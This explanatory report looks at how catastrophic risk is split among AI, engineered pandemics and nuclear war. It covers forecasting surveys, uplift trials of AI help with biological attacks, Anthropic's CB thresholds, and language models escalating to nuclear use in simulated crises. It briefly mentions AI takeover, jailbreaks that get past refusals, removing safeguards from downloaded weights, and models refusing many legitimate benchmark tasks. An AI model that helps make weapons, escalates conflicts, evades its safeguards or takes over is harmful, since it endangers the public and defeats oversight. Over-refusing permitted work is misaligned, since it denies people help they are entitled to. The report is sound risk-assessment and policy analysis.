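For laboratory leaks, the organisers did count fractions. If a panel of experts thought there was a 30% chance that an outbreak came from a laboratory, it would count as 0.3 of a leak. This works because the outbreak either came from a laboratory or didn't, and the fraction is the estimated probability that it did. It would be a mistake to count the pandemic in the first version as half an AI event and half a biotechnology event, because there is no doubt about what happened and both technologies were necessary.

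### Why the rows don't sum to the total

Ord's estimates for individual risks sum to about 19%, including 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. His total is lower, at 1 in 6 (17%), because it counts a century with two catastrophes only once. If the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is about 82%, which leaves a total risk of 18%, close to 1 in 6.

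Ord points out that if the risks are independent, the largest ones matter more than their size suggests. With his figures, removing the risk from AI would reduce the total by about 9.1 percentage points, and removing the risk from engineered pandemics would reduce it by about 2.8. His estimate for AI is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, but removing the AI risk would reduce the total by 3.2 times as much. Independence is only an approximation, however, since a war between great powers might make a nuclear exchange, a biological attack and a reckless AI project all more likely.

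One tally of the answers to Metaculus's conditional questions reportedly came to 132%. Joint causes could explain the excess, since attributable fractions can add up to more than 100% when a catastrophe has more than one cause. But there are at least two other possible explanations, so the extra 32 points are not necessarily the share of catastrophes with joint causes. Different people answer different questions, so those who worry about AI may supply one number and those who worry about nuclear war another, even if nobody believes in a total of 132%. A century may also contain several catastrophes. If a nuclear war in 2035 and an unrelated pandemic in 2060 each killed a tenth of humanity, both causes could count.

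If catastrophe has one cause in 68 of 100 possible futures and two in the other 32, the causes' shares sum to 132%. The sum would be the same whether each of those 32 futures contained one AI-designed pandemic or a pandemic and a separate nuclear war. To distinguish these cases, a forecasting site would have to ask the same people all the questions, restrict the questions to the first catastrophe, and add one about whether AI and a pathogen would both be necessary for it.

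A sum below the total doesn't rule out double counting either. The Oxford survey's rows sum to 17.6%, less than its overall 19%, even though they count nuclear war twice, once in its own row and once under all war. In the tournament, the superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters sum to about 8% for catastrophe and 0.47% for extinction, while their separate estimates of the total were 9% and 1%. About half of their extinction risk has no named cause. They may have reserved it for unknown dangers, but using medians can also produce such a gap, even if no one considered unknown dangers.

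Suppose three forecasters estimate the risk of catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Each gives 9% to a different one of the three and 1% to each of the other two, for a total of about 11%. But the median estimate for every technology is 1%, so the three medians sum to 3%.

The experts' figures err in the other direction, because their medians for AI (12%) and nuclear weapons (8%) already add up to their 20% total before pathogens are included. The AI median comes from 30 specialists and the nuclear median from 13 others, so comparing the two rows also means comparing two groups of people. This matters because people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others.

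There is also little evidence about which group's estimates are more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the questions settled so far did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. On questions about years after 2030, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts with each other, which may have helped them predict one another's answers.

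Even the form of the question can change an answer. A commenter on the tournament's announcement pointed to a survey of the public in which asking for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", produced estimates about a million times lower than asking for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to this effect. If the effect changed every estimate by the same factor, the shares would stay the same. But it might well be stronger for dangers that people have never thought about, and in 2022 fewer people had thought about the danger from AI than about nuclear war.

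### AI as a risk factor

Some causes of catastrophe have no row in Ord's table because they work through the ones that do. He calls them existential risk factors, and his main example is war between great powers. War could lead to nuclear attacks, to the use of engineered pathogens, or to a race to deploy unsafe AI. Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the total risk at its present level with the risk if the factor were as low as possible:

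contribution of a factor = P(X at its present level) − P(X at its minimum)

Marginal risk can also be estimated for a social condition instead of a technology, here with X as any existential catastrophe. Ord guesses that about a tenth of existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that the great powers would not go to war. A tenth of his total estimate of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points he assigns to nuclear war.

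In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argue that effects of AI which researchers had already documented could make other catastrophes more likely, even without superintelligence. AI can change the balance of power between states, and between states and large companies. It can also degrade the information that people need to respond to a crisis together. During a pandemic that AI did not cause, for instance, recommendation algorithms that spread false claims about a vaccine could raise the death toll.

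The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). On the "decisive" view, AI causes an existential catastrophe through one overwhelming event, typically a takeover by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" view, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and insecure computer systems weaken institutions over many years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. A table that attributed this collapse to the final shock would leave out most of AI's contribution.

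Some forecasters treat gradual harm as evidence about extinction. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters which future events would most change their estimates of extinction from AI. The second most informative question they compared was about AI systems taking over administrative decisions with serious effects, such as preventing at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. The top five also included a question about biology, whether pathogens capable of causing extinction are feasible.

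Calling AI a risk factor also has drawbacks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attach no probabilities to the pathways they describe, and almost any technology that strengthens governments or carries information could qualify as a risk factor. AI may also reduce some of the same risks. One tournament team observed that AI might make a nuclear first strike more feasible, less feasible, or neither, and that it might help people develop medical countermeasures as well as biological weapons. Ord's formula can account for this, since a contribution can be negative, but only if somebody can estimate the effects in both directions. And if an AI deliberately set out to kill people, listing it only as a background condition would be odd.

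AI therefore seems to belong both in a row of its own, for takeovers, and as a factor affecting other rows. Whether the two contributions can be added depends on the rule for what the AI row counts. Suppose the risk from engineered pandemics would be half as large without AI. In Ord's table that half is about 1.7 percentage points, which one could add to his 10% for unaligned AI if all of it came from misuse. Adding the equivalent amount to the tournament's AI figures would count many of the same pandemics twice, because the tournament's but-for rule already covers them.

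### From shares to spending

The superforecasters' median estimate of catastrophic risk was almost twice as high for nuclear weapons as for AI, but they did not recommend dividing funding in that proportion. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave the most to AI on all three questions, before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk after the tournament. A likely reason for the difference is that they thought AI risk received too little of the existing money and effort. The best use of an extra dollar depends on how much others already spend and how much risk the dollar can remove, and the risk estimates don't measure either.

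Overlap also affects estimates of a measure's benefit. If the superforecasters' estimates of 2.13% for AI and 0.8% for engineered pathogens are right, and both include the same 0.5 percentage points of risk from AI-made pandemics, screening DNA orders could reduce both risks. A funder who counts only the reduction in pathogen risk would then overlook some of the effect on AI risk. But if one programme removed all the AI risk and another removed all the pathogen risk, together they would remove 2.43 points rather than 2.93, because the shared risk can be removed only once.

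In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Shahar Avin and colleagues classify scenarios by which critical systems are damaged, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it, rather than by technology. An AI-designed pandemic attacks the human body, spreads as the virus copies itself and travellers carry it, and goes uncontained if, say, nobody screens DNA orders or vaccine factories start slowly. A natural pandemic would be classified in much the same way, so a funder using this scheme would notice that faster vaccine production helps in both cases. Similarly, a solar storm and a cyberattack can both disable power grids, and spare transformers might help after either.

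The scheme is most useful for deciding how to spend on resilience, where the origin of the damage matters least. It is less useful for deciding whether an AI developer should test a model for biological capabilities, because that depends on how many additional pandemics the model would make possible. It also offers little protection against an AI takeover, since an intelligent opponent could look for systems people had left undefended.

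## AI-assisted biological weapons: measuring what AI adds

Researchers can use experiments to measure part of what AI adds to biological risk. In an uplift trial, they give volunteers the same task and randomly assign them to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. Because the assignment is random, any difference in results too large to be luck must come from the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift, in its usual sense, as a change in human performance "attributable to AI access". An uplift trial applies the but-for test to a group of people instead of a single event. It measures only how well people do a task, though, and most of the work of estimating the risk of an epidemic comes after that.

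### Attack plans on paper

OpenAI ran one of the first trials with a control group and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making and releasing a biological threat. Half of each group could use GPT-4, then the company's best model. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was higher among those with GPT-4, by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

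The same month, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Small teams had up to seven weeks to plan an attack, and experts judged whether the plans could work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that there were 15 teams, and that plans made with AI were not significantly better than those made without it (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 64% of the time. With so few teams, though, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

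*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the evidence available at the time that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also pointed out that an attack takes more than information, since someone has to make and release a physical agent before anyone is harmed. That is a good reason to distrust trials of written plans, which could mislead in either direction. They could overstate what AI adds, because a plan that looks excellent can fail at the first laboratory step, or understate it, because a model that adds little to a plan might still help someone whose experiment has just gone wrong.

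### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Nobody gave them a method, and they had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. About half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The organisers blocked AI tools for everyone else, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

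The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Other results favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing human cells (69% against 55%), and it was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers fitted this model only after seeing how few people finished.

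These ratios can be converted into the attributable fraction, which is the marginal risk divided by the total. If AI multiplies success by 1.42, about 30% of the AI group's successes are attributable to AI. The two ends of the interval give −35% and 62%, so the data are compatible both with AI hindering novices and with AI accounting for most of their successes. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work turned out to be much harder than they had assumed.

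Some of the reasons for the weak result may not last. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people are getting more practice with them. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

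Uplift seems much larger when the whole task takes place on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the laboratory trial with one in which novices answered eight sets of biological questions on screen. Those with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A company that tested its model only with on-screen questions would attribute far more of an attacker's ability to AI than the laboratory results support.

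Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the largest trial of planning since then. They asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with about 140 people working on biology. Some planned without an AI model, some planned with it, and some wrote a plan without it and used it to revise the plan a day later. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had used the model. The researchers had decided in advance to call an uplift "material" only if it was statistically significant and was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. By this standard, they found no material uplift in biology. Only the radiological plans met it, and Amazon says that it then added safeguards, retested the model and found that it no longer exceeded the limits.

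A standard this strict protects against false alarms, but a model that helped people write new plans and not revise old ones would be judged harmless. The attacks were also necessarily only planned, not carried out.

A developer can also give the comparison group a rival's AI model instead of internet access alone. If both groups did equally badly, this would be some evidence that the new model adds little to what an attacker could already use, but it wouldn't show how much either model adds beyond a search engine.

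### Language models and design tools

All these trials concern chatbots that answer questions in ordinary language. Biologists also use AI systems, often called biological design tools, that learn from DNA or protein data and propose new molecules. Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that language models may let more people do what experts can already do, while design tools may let experts do things that nobody could do before. An uplift trial with novices could completely miss the risk from experts using design tools.

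*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, examined what AI design tools add to the methods biologists already have. The Academies' committee concluded that the tools could help to design single molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, mainly because nobody had the data to train them for it. Anyone with a design would still have to make and test it. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, cites the Academies in saying that AI can speed up several stages of biologists' cycle of designing, building and testing. It adds that AI has already helped to design viruses that attack bacteria. This goes slightly beyond the limit the committee described, although these viruses do not infect people and are far simpler than those that cause pandemics.

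The two kinds of AI are also becoming hard to separate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that a general AI system may lower the expertise people need to use a design tool, because it can pick the right tool, operate it and explain the output. Researchers have begun to test this directly. *ABC-Bench* (2026) compares AI agents with experienced biologists who can program, and who had up to five hours for each task. Some of the models refused so many tasks that their scores are a poor measure of their abilities.

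The trials can attribute to a language model an improvement that also depended on a design tool. Many design tools are free to download, so the internet group has them too but can't use them. If the AI group succeeds by having a language model run the tool, the trial measures the whole improvement as the language model's effect, although neither would have been enough alone. A trial that gave everyone the language model and only half of them the design tool would measure the same improvement as the tool's effect.

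### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses trials to help decide whether a model adds too much risk. In its trial of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Those given the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Anthropic had estimated beforehand that the added risk would be acceptable at an uplift of up to 2.8 times but not at five times.

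The result was below the lower limit, but Anthropic still turned on its stricter protections. It describes this as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. An academic trial tests whether the data rule out the assumption that AI adds nothing, whereas Anthropic tested whether the data ruled out the possibility that AI adds a lot. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions from similar numbers without either being mistaken, but Anthropic's is more sensible for a danger of this size.

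By 2026 Anthropic had two biological and chemical thresholds. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's documents, describes one of them, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold. AI helped experts as well as beginners. In a trial that Anthropic reported in the model's system card, biologists with doctorates scored 64% with AI and 37% with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable.

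Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2, its threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The company calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

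The change in wording looks substantive, because the two wordings are different tests of causation. "Significantly help" resembles the old legal test of whether something was a substantial factor. "Functionally substitute" tests whether AI could take the place of one particular component, the world-class specialist. Suppose a team that already has a good specialist would succeed 10% of the time alone and 50% of the time with a model. The attributable fraction for AI is 80%, so the model meets the threshold for helping. But it has not replaced anybody, so it may not meet the new threshold. There is a case for the new wording, since such specialists may be the real bottleneck, but a threshold based on it will miss some large marginal risks.

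Anthropic also decided that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points to the company's reliance on labour-intensive evaluations. The latest new automated test it found for this threshold was from May 2026. Expert trials are slow, and Anthropic has been releasing models every few months, so such a judgement can easily rest on fewer new measurements than the one before.

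### From a better novice to an epidemic

Even a precise measure of uplift would cover only one step toward an epidemic. Someone has to try to cause one, the attempt has to produce a working agent, and the agent has to spread before anyone detects and contains it. The yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by the probabilities of the two later steps.

An example with invented figures shows how helping novices could change the total risk. Suppose 100 novices worldwide would like to cause an epidemic, and one in ten tries in a given year. One attempt in a hundred yields a working agent, and one agent in a hundred kills at least 100,000 people. The risk from novices is then 0.1% a year. States, skilled scientists and laboratory accidents, which AI doesn't affect in this example, add another 0.2%. If AI makes novices five times as likely to produce a working agent, the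 risk from them rises to 0.5%, and the total a little more than doubles, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey about Hong's trial, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, and to 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. That is close to the 1.2% that the invented figures give for a tenfold uplift. The match doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned this way, but they clearly did not think that most of the risk comes from novices who lack only laboratory skill.

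The same people had expected AI to help more than it did. Their median forecast for the trial was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Among those who answered again after learning the results, the median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The number of people who would attempt a biological attack is the hardest figure to estimate. Williams reports that many forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that anyone would choose a biological weapon, because nobody can aim it and other weapons are easier to use. Others replied that a group wanting to kill everybody would not care about aim. Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas, and failed partly because its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. A well-funded group like that might gain more from AI than a lone beginner would. The FBI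 concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a government scientist who worked with anthrax, and AI would probably have added nothing to what he could do. AI could also increase the number of attempts if people who had thought they couldn't carry out an attack came to believe they could. Uplift trials don't measure this effect, because the organisers recruit the participants.

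Several studies have tried to combine the whole chain into a single estimate. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached various levels of ability. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead builds a model from historical cases and expert judgement, and covers only attacks by lone individuals. The attributable fractions below are calculated from the figures in these two studies and those of Parry and colleagues.

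| Assumption about AI | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test (2025 study) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 80% |
| It enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus (2025 study) | 0.3% | 1.25% | 76% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA screening (2025 study) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 25% |
| It raises novices' success in the laboratory fivefold (Parry and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 57% |
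| It enables 10 more in every 100 science graduates to make such a virus, and helps plan attacks (GovAI) | 0.15% | 1.0% | 85% |

GovAI estimates the increase in its last row at 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

The "before" column in the 2025 study shows what the experts expected for 2028, given the AI they thought would exist by then. The 80% is therefore the share due to AI being better than they expected. The share due to all AI could be higher.

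The 1.5% is also hard to reconcile with a later forecast. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the test in question, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the experts meant their answers literally, the forecast for 2028 should now be about 1.5%. Yet the later panel, asked after o3 had passed the test, gave 0.3%. The panels were different, and the second question counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars as well as those that killed 100,000 people, but that wider definition should have raised the answer. The most likely explanation is that people who imagine an AI passing a hard test also imagine it being useful in a laboratory, and that o3 turned out to be less useful there than its score suggested. The 80% is then better read as AI's share of the risk if it really gave people a virologist's practical ability.

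### Who has to act

If the risk is attributed to AI, the natural remedy is to make models refuse dangerous requests and to filter their output. This works only while a developer controls access, because anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The 0.4% figure in the table assumes that the law keeps the weights of the most capable models private and that companies prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's refusals. Safeguards also hinder legitimate biologists, which gives companies a reason to relax them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one public model this year.

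If the risk comes from obtaining DNA, the remedy is to screen orders. The United States has done this mainly through conditions on research funding. A 2024 framework from the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that check both the customer and the order. Companies initially had to look for matches over stretches of 200 DNA letters. From October 2026, they were to check stretches of 50 letters and also screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if the organism is on no official list. The May 2025 executive order on gain-of-function research told the science office to revise or replace the framework. Ram gives 13 October as the date when companies must meet the broader standard and says the standard has no clear playbook.

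Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory across the EU. The forecasters who gave the 0.4% figure assumed that major economies would require screening by law. A rule tied to research grants is weaker, because a private buyer can look for a company that does not screen.

Design tools make screening harder because they can generate sequences that do not resemble any on a screening list. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2025 that screening software missed some AI-designed sequences until its makers updated it. This gap is the main argument for checking what a sequence does, but predicting function from sequence is still difficult, and a company that flags too many sequences will delay ordinary research.

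The table can't show how much of the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is due to safeguards and how much to screening. Both may prevent some of the same epidemics, since an attacker stopped by a model's refusal never places an order that screening could catch. A government that already has strict screening should therefore ask how much model safeguards would add, which may be much less than 0.85 percentage points.

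The case for vaccines and disease surveillance depends least on agreement about attribution. Williams reports that forecasters most often put the historical rate of epidemics that kill more than 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, nearly all of them natural. Many thought modern medicine had lowered that rate. Faster vaccine production helps whatever the origin of an outbreak, so it could be worth paying for even if AI added nothing to the risk. But it helps only after people have fallen ill. It also places no obligations on AI developers or DNA companies, so the public pays for a risk that those industries may be increasing.

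## AI in nuclear command and control

AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but nuclear weapons already exist, and the worry is that AI could lead someone to fire them. A war that began this way would require both the weapons and the AI's mistake, so the but-for test would attribute it fully to each. But eliminating the weapons would prevent any nuclear war, while removing AI from nuclear command would prevent only those that AI would have caused.

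### Where AI could enter

In early warning, which means detecting missiles in flight and judging whether they are an attack, AI could sort the signals from satellites and radars. In decision support, the analysis and advice given to a leader, it could recommend a response. In the extreme case, it could hold launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, and fire them without human approval.

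Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered making nuclear retaliation fully automatic, because it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, that would have launched the surviving missiles if it could not contact the leadership. Soviet officials apparently chose a version called Perimetr instead, which passes launch authority to field commanders but still needs a person to launch the missiles.

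Geist and Lohn draw on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where specialists in AI and nuclear security tried to look ahead to 2040. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely, but they did not agree on how. Some thought nuclear war was too complicated, and the data too scarce, for AI to change much. Others wanted to keep algorithms out of every nuclear decision. Many worried that an enemy could sabotage an AI adviser by hacking it, tampering with its training data, or moving forces in a pattern that misled it.

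AI could also raise the risk from outside the command system. Russia and China keep some missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a first strike. If they believed that American AI could find the launchers, they might plan to fire at the first warning. A launcher that has been found may still escape by moving while the attacking missile is in flight. Geist and Lohn report that covering one launcher would take three large warheads from a missile with a ten-minute flight time. But fear of losing the launchers could make Russia or China quicker to fire, even if the AI did not work.

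### Blame for the false alarms

Investigators had to divide the blame for nuclear false alarms long before anyone proposed using modern AI. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains how the American system worked. Satellites scanned for the heat of rocket engines, then radars for the missiles themselves. If the signals were unclear, duty officers at four command posts compared what they saw. They could then call in senior commanders for a "threat assessment conference", and finally the president.

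From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 initial discussions about possible threats to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences, and the president never had to join. Two concerned real events, a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch, and computers caused the other two.

On 9 November 1979, test data entered the live warning system and looked like a mass attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* recounts how the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to call Carter when he learned that the warning was false.

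On 3 June 1980 a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. The officers soon concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

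The cause was a faulty chip at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into 2s, and NORAD had no way of seeing what it was sending. The alarm happened again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. According to the Department of Defense's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (1980), a program change meant to recognise the error did not immediately do so.

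GAO, Congress's auditing office, blamed the false warnings of this period on a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures. It also criticised fragmented management and the Air Force's 1979 decision to accept a computer system that GAO had warned was deficient. Hart and Goldwater credited the operators, writing that "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information, and denied that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war. GAO later told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since sending crews to their bombers is a much smaller step than ordering an attack.

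Hart and Goldwater were investigating a computer fault, so they naturally took the missiles on both sides as given. They also defended the order to start the engines, because missiles from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and missiles from submarines could arrive sooner. The chip was dangerous only because of those missiles and the need to react before they landed. In a payroll computer, the same fault would have put the wrong number on a payslip. The chip got the blame because its failure was what had changed that night.

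In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The usual explanation is that satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines. The danger depended on the sunlight, the satellite software and a policy of reacting quickly, and Petrov's judgement was one reason it went no further.

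### Could AI reduce the risk?

An AI system might have recognised the sunlight as a false alarm. Geist and Lohn argue that AI could make early warning more reliable, which would ease an old dilemma. A country that fears losing its missiles may plan to launch them while an attack is under way, but this makes every false alarm more dangerous. If AI analysis prevented more mistakes than it caused, the marginal risk from AI would be negative.

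It might not. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so developers would have to train the system largely on simulated attacks. The officers in 1980 relied on inconsistencies between their screens. A system that merged the data into one convincing picture could hide them, unless officers could still see what each sensor had detected. And if false alarms became rare, officers might be more inclined to believe the next one.

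Some invented numbers show how these effects could offset each other. The yearly risk of war from a false alarm is the number of serious false alarms per year, multiplied by the chance that officers believe one and the chance that leaders then launch:

| | False alarms a year | Officers believe one | Leaders then launch | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.005% |
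| AI halves the number of alarms | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0025% |
| AI halves the number, but officers trust alarms more | 0.25 | 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0075% |

AI halves the risk in the middle row and raises it by half in the bottom row, even though it is an equally good detector in both. Its attributable fraction in the bottom row is 33%. If leaders were ten times less likely to launch on a warning, the risk in that row would fall from 0.0075% to 0.00075%, but AI's share would still be 33%.

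The workshop participants thought the riskiest period would come just after AI made something new possible, before people understood its weaknesses. Geist and Lohn add that even a reliable system might encourage an aggressor who believed the system could predict how far to push a rival. A developer could make a warning system's false alarms rarer by making it less sensitive, but it would then be more likely to miss a real attack.

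### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models mostly concern decision support. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame in which models played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models were prone to sudden escalation, some of it nuclear.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the disputed area. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately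 in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more cautious than it was.

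The game's rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side won by gaining enough territory. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, and civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne's results are therefore good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it, but weak evidence about what they would advise a real president.

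Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions instead. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model was advising. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in under 2%.

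The gap between 2% and 95% is partly due to the first being a share of choices and the second a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 48% of such games would include it. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the rules, the deadlines, the models and the way each crisis built up.

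Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked the same model twice could therefore get conflicting advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

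Models also chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of this difference may reflect the countries' actual policies. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* describes an earlier test, covering foreign policy more widely, in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. Such rankings seem to depend heavily on the questions and the models.

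Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues put human players through the same test, so their escalation rates are not estimates of marginal risk. Jensen and colleagues do cite a wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But that wargame compares models with people, and the realistic case is a person advised by a model. Researchers could measure the effect of that advice by running something like an uplift trial with military officers.

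### Human control, more time or fewer weapons on alert

If the danger is that AI will launch nuclear weapons by itself, the remedy is to keep the launch decision with people. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has now made a similar statement.

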